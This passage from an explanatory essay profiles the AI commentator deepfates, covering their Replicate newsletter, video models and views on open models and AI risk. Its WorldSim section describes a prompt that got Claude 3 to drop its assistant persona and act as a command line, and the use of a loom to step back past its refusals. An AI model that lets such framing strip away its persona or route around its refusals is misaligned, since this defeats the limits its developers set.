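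If a model did write some of it, authorship is harder to assign. Anthropic compares a language model after its first phase of training to an author who has to imagine the characters' minds. By that comparison, the worried official would be the model's character, deepfates the model's editor, and the "deepfates" in the file another character.

The file also works as the "about" page that most writers have on their sites. It ends with a "Known Digital Footprint", which lists deepfates' website, social media accounts and code, and then strongly warns readers not to investigate any of it. The list includes memery, a program that finds memes, under the sinister label "coordination tools". The warning makes the links more tempting, so the officials, whose last line is "Welcome to the Deep Fates Program", end up spreading what they are trying to contain.

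Some of the middle is heavy going, with one threat after another to "coherence" or "continuity". A reader of *Language Ex Machina*, a LessWrong essay that also plays with the question of who wrote it, complained of one passage that "it's still fog" whether a model or a person produced it. The complaint partly applies here, because vague language in a parody of officials is funny for a paragraph or two, and deepfates keeps it up for longer.

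deepfates had tried a shorter version of the joke in September 2021, in a text on GitHub titled "Just a story, don't worry about it". It purports to be an excerpt from a science fiction novel of 2016, in which the language model GPT-3 turns to the reader and installs a "narrative virus" in their mind. OpenAI didn't release GPT-3 until 2020, so the novel is almost certainly invented. The opening was probably also a prompt, since someone who wanted GPT-3 to talk menacingly to its readers could get there by describing a book in which it already did.

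## Open models, WorldSim and what deepfates says about AI's benefits and risks

At Replicate, deepfates also wrote *Replicate Intelligence*, a weekly bulletin for the company's mailing list. Replicate's blog has twelve issues, dated May 24 to August 23, 2024, with two weeks off in July.

The bulletin *Replicate Intelligence* was about open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Closed models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, stay on their makers' computers, and customers pay to send them text. In *Replicate Intelligence #1*, deepfates (2024) told readers they didn't need more news about "the closed AI platforms", because everyone was already talking about those, and promised "the DIY hacker stuff" instead.

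Most of the first picks fit that description. One was a tutorial that works through the arithmetic of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, one operation at a time. Another was OpenGlass, a pair of smart glasses that costs $20 to build. A small camera and a battery attach to any frame, and the device uses one model to interpret the camera's images and Llama 3 to talk about them.

In the first issue, deepfates broke the rule against closed platforms. Anthropic had found a feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers turned the feature up tenfold, Claude answered as if it were the bridge, and Anthropic let the public talk to this version. deepfates announced this in capital letters, then pointed readers to free code for trying similar experiments on open models. Two weeks later, in *Replicate Intelligence #3*, deepfates featured Garden State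 Llama, a language model devoted to New Jersey.

In *Replicate Intelligence #5*, deepfates wrote that big companies were investing in large models that handle several kinds of media, while open-source enthusiasts were working on more accessible models for particular tasks. A speech-to-text program from the previous issue shows the appeal of these specialized models. It runs in a browser tab, so people can use it without a powerful computer and without sending their recordings to anyone.

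The contrast is less clear in the rest of the newsletter. In *Replicate Intelligence #9*, deepfates (2024) recommended two open tools, a small language model from Google and a program from Meta for cutting objects out of videos. Hobbyists were often adapting what big companies had decided to give away, and those companies could decide not to give away later tools.

Replicate makes money when people run models on its machines, so the newsletter was also advertising. In *Replicate intelligence #10*, deepfates made fun of this by signing off with "Consume and obey. Eat at Joe's. Run AI with an API on Replicate." In *Replicate Intelligence #4*, deepfates (2024) reported that X had banned them for changing their profile picture to the old Twitter logo and announcing "WE ARE SO BACK". The ban may be why the link to the slop post was dead by October.

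In *Replicate Intelligence #12*, deepfates described using deepfake software to become "Hot Mark Zuckerberg", and ended by wondering whether they themselves were real. They also published *flux-hot-zuck*, an image model that responds to the word "ZUCK". The model has 326 recorded runs, which at about 1.2 cents each would have brought Replicate roughly four dollars in total.

### WorldSim

Two months before the newsletter began, deepfates organized an evening at Replicate's San Francisco office with Nous Research, a startup known for open models. Karan Malhotra of Nous demonstrated WorldSim, which makes a language model behave like a computer's command line and then uses that imaginary computer to simulate worlds. Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, recorded the demonstration and included about nine minutes of it in *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024).

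On a command line, a person operates a computer by typing commands such as "cd", which moves to another folder, and "ls", which lists a folder's contents. Malhotra wanted Claude 3 to respond as the computer would, which meant getting it to stop acting like a polite assistant.

Malhotra got the idea for how to do this from Claude's standing instructions, which Amanda Askell of Anthropic had published. They describe "the assistant" in the third person, while people instructing GPT-4 usually wrote "you are". To Malhotra, this suggested that Anthropic also saw the assistant as one character among many, and that a user could ask the character to step aside. So Malhotra told Claude in the prompt that the assistant was in a "CLI mood" (command-line interface), that the human was dealing with the simulator directly, and that capital letters, punctuation and even meaning were optional.

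Malhotra then typed "cd". Claude was predicting what a computer would print next, and no real computer was running the command. Its later replies tended to be consistent with the folders it had already made up.

The first folders were ordinary, such as documents and downloads. A few commands later, Claude's output included an administrator's password and a folder of hidden truths, neither of which Malhotra had requested. Malhotra then typed that there should be a folder called "companies". It contained folders for Apple, Google, Anthropic and others, and Anthropic's folder contained a classified folder with a program for simulating worlds. When Malhotra ran the program, it displayed "Welcome to the Anthropic World Simulator" and a list of commands, including "create" and "destroy".

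Malhotra created a universe and asked for Twitter but forgot to say when it should appear, so it existed from the beginning of time. Nobody posted for 4.5 billion years, until humans evolved, joined and immediately started fighting.

Malhotra took the program to be the simulator behind the assistant, or at least "some face of it". The demonstration doesn't establish that, because a model that can play an assistant can also play a command line, and secret folders full of hidden truths could easily come from stories about hackers. Malhotra also shaped what the audience saw by using a tool called a loom to step back when Claude refused something and to save the conversations that went well, which is close to the way cyborgists work.

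The recording "went completely viral", according to Latent Space. deepfates puts the audience at more than 800,000 views, a figure that comes only from them, and says they framed the video as "alpha leaked to Twitter". (Alpha is traders' slang for valuable information that few people have.)

Other people's projects are better evidence of the event's influence. Rob Haisfield credited the demonstration with introducing him to the "spellcraft side of prompt engineering", and Malhotra introduced him to his co-founder. Their product, WebSim, began as a one-day hackathon project. A user types any web address, real or invented, and Claude writes a page that might be there, with links to more invented pages.

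deepfates says the event kicked off a year of "simulative AI". Latent Space roughly agrees, but also lists forerunners. Jonas Degrave of Google DeepMind had persuaded ChatGPT to imitate a computer not long after its launch, and the game AI Dungeon had used GPT-2 to improvise adventures before that. WorldSim made an existing trick popular and gave it a much larger subject.

Latent Space valued it for finding a use for hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. In an invented world, that is "a feature and a gift to dance with". It is more worrying when the invented world includes real people. One early WebSim demonstration let visitors "log in" to Elon Musk's email and read made-up messages.

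WorldSim later went offline. In *Replicate Intelligence #2*, deepfates (2024) announced its return and quoted Matt Muir, who writes the newsletter Web Curios. Muir said that most work on AI and creativity "leaves me very cold", but that he was leaving to "inflict some plagues on my medieval peasants".

The best-known event of deepfates' time promoting open models thus depended on a closed one. Malhotra gave the prompt away, but anyone who used it as written needed access to Claude 3, which Anthropic could withdraw at any time. Anthropic retired one of the Claude 3 models in 2025, and deepfates helped hold its funeral. If the model had been open, people could have kept their own copies and continued using it.

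### Video models and the sale to Cloudflare

On January 24, 2025, Replicate announced that customers could fine-tune HunyuanVideo, an open video model from the Chinese company Tencent. deepfates trained versions in the styles of *Twin Peaks*, *Dune*, *Cowboy Bebop* and others, and built Repflix, a site resembling Netflix, for comparing the results. Each version is a good example of a model for a single task. HunyuanVideo could already generate people walking through a room, so the extra training only had to supply the look of one film or series.

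Meanwhile, Replicate was adding more closed models to its platform. On May 22, 2025, it announced that customers could use OpenAI's latest models and Google's Imagen 4, almost exactly a year after deepfates had set closed models aside in the newsletter. In July, a headline on Replicate's blog read "Open source video is back", which suggests that open video models had fallen behind for a while. On November 17, Replicate announced that it was joining Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites.

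It still offered open models, including new ones. But a hosting company has to offer what its customers want to run, and by 2025 many of them evidently wanted closed models too.

### AI as a mirror

deepfates made their fullest statement about AI in the ninth newsletter, on August 2, 2024. They were enthusiastic about what individuals could now do, writing that anyone with a laptop or a phone could be a publisher or a movie studio. They also thought that automating work people had done by hand for decades would be good for the world at large.

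deepfates then warned that a model is a mirror made of our language, our videos and "the things we chose to share", so it reflects people more than it reflects the world. When people use it to make pictures, stories and judgments, they wrote, they amplify their own biases and flaws. Future models will learn from that output, and common sense will change with them. deepfates admitted that this might sound depressing, but said that people have always changed their surroundings and then adapted to the result. They added that AI speeds up this cycle and that feedback loops are "very sensitive to initial conditions".

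As a hypothetical example, suppose 51% of the doctors in a huge collection of pictures are women, and each new image model exaggerates the majority in its training data by squaring the odds, so that 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. If each model after the first is trained only on pictures made by the previous one, 78% of the doctors would be women after five rounds. If the collection started at 49%, 22% would be.

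deepfates drew an encouraging conclusion from this sensitivity, telling readers that "you personally have a great deal of influence over that future world". That is hard to believe of most readers. In a collection of a billion doctors, moving from 49% to 51% means changing 20 million pictures. A company that assembles training data could do it, and deepfates later took a job making such data, but a person with a laptop could not.

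The phrase "the things we chose to share" also overlooks people who didn't choose to share their work as training data. The studios whose films and television series were used for deepfates' video models chose to release them, which is different from choosing to let someone train a model on them. An artist whose style appears in a model could fairly say that they never agreed to be part of the mirror.

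In a 2026 Bluesky post, deepfates called AI mostly "cool" and empowering. Many Bluesky users disagreed with this view of AI. Futurism's *Get Attie Here* (2026) covered the reaction to Attie, an AI app from Bluesky that lets people design their own feeds without writing code. "Cool!" one user replied. "How do we block it?" The joke has a serious point, because a tool empowers the people who use it, but everyone else has to live with what they make. deepfates had allowed for this in the slop post by including "unwanted" in the definition of slop.

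Small open models raise the same problem in a more dangerous form. In the presentation *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the MIT researcher Thompson compares two possible futures. If only big models are highly capable, a few companies or countries dominate and poorer countries fall behind. If small models are highly capable too, developing countries get better tools, and "so do cybercriminals". Once a criminal has downloaded a model, a company can't cut off access the way it could by closing an account. The concentration of power in the first future is deepfates' best argument for open models, and the criminal use in the second is the best argument against them. Which argument matters more depends on how much harm a small model can help someone do, and that changes as small models improve.

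deepfates' complaint that alignment research is too concerned with control has a strong answer as well. People and AI systems may change together, as deepfates hopes, but the change could go badly. If it does, people will need to be able to correct the AI or switch it off. Researchers who work on control can say that they are protecting the chance to try again.

### Whether deepfates is an accelerationist

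In these statements, deepfates doesn't say whether AI could wipe out humanity, or whether governments should regulate it or pause its development. They may have said more in posts on X that have since disappeared. They do discuss dangers closer to daily life, such as bias and the popularity of AI romance chatbots. They also covered TotalRecall, a tool for inspecting the record that a Microsoft Copilot+ computer can store of its owner's activity.

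In the ninth newsletter, deepfates welcomes a way for organizations to train a language model together on scattered computers, without one huge data centre, and calls it a step towards "democratizing access to frontier AI capabilities". Nous Research was working on something similar, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 384* that it might be a big deal or "a nothingburger". deepfates doesn't mention the drawback that governments would find a pause in AI development much harder to enforce if such methods worked for the most powerful models, because watching the big data centres would no longer be enough.

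There is no sign that deepfates uses the label "skeptical accelerationist", though it might seem reasonable for someone with these views. Accelerationism has at least two meanings. Clark distinguishes effective accelerationists, or e/accs, who expect humans to have a bright future and object to anything that stops them using technology, from the philosopher Nick Land, who expects AI to replace humans. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* quotes a blunt version of the e/acc objection from the investor Marc Andreessen, who claims that slowing AI down "will cost human lives", which he considers a form of murder.

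deepfates is a long way from Land, since in the mirror letter people are still doing "weird funny little human things" after each round of change. They share the e/accs' pleasure in new tools and their belief that people will decide what happens. But they don't argue that slowing down would be wrong, and that is the part that makes someone an accelerationist. "Skeptical" fits better, given how much they write about bias and slop.

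An e/acc could reply that caution also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that AI would have found sooner. deepfates doesn't answer this in the letter, and the argument there could support either side. If early conditions matter as much as deepfates thinks, people who want good models have a reason to build them quickly, before others build worse ones, but also a reason to slow down, because mistakes made now would be the hardest to undo.
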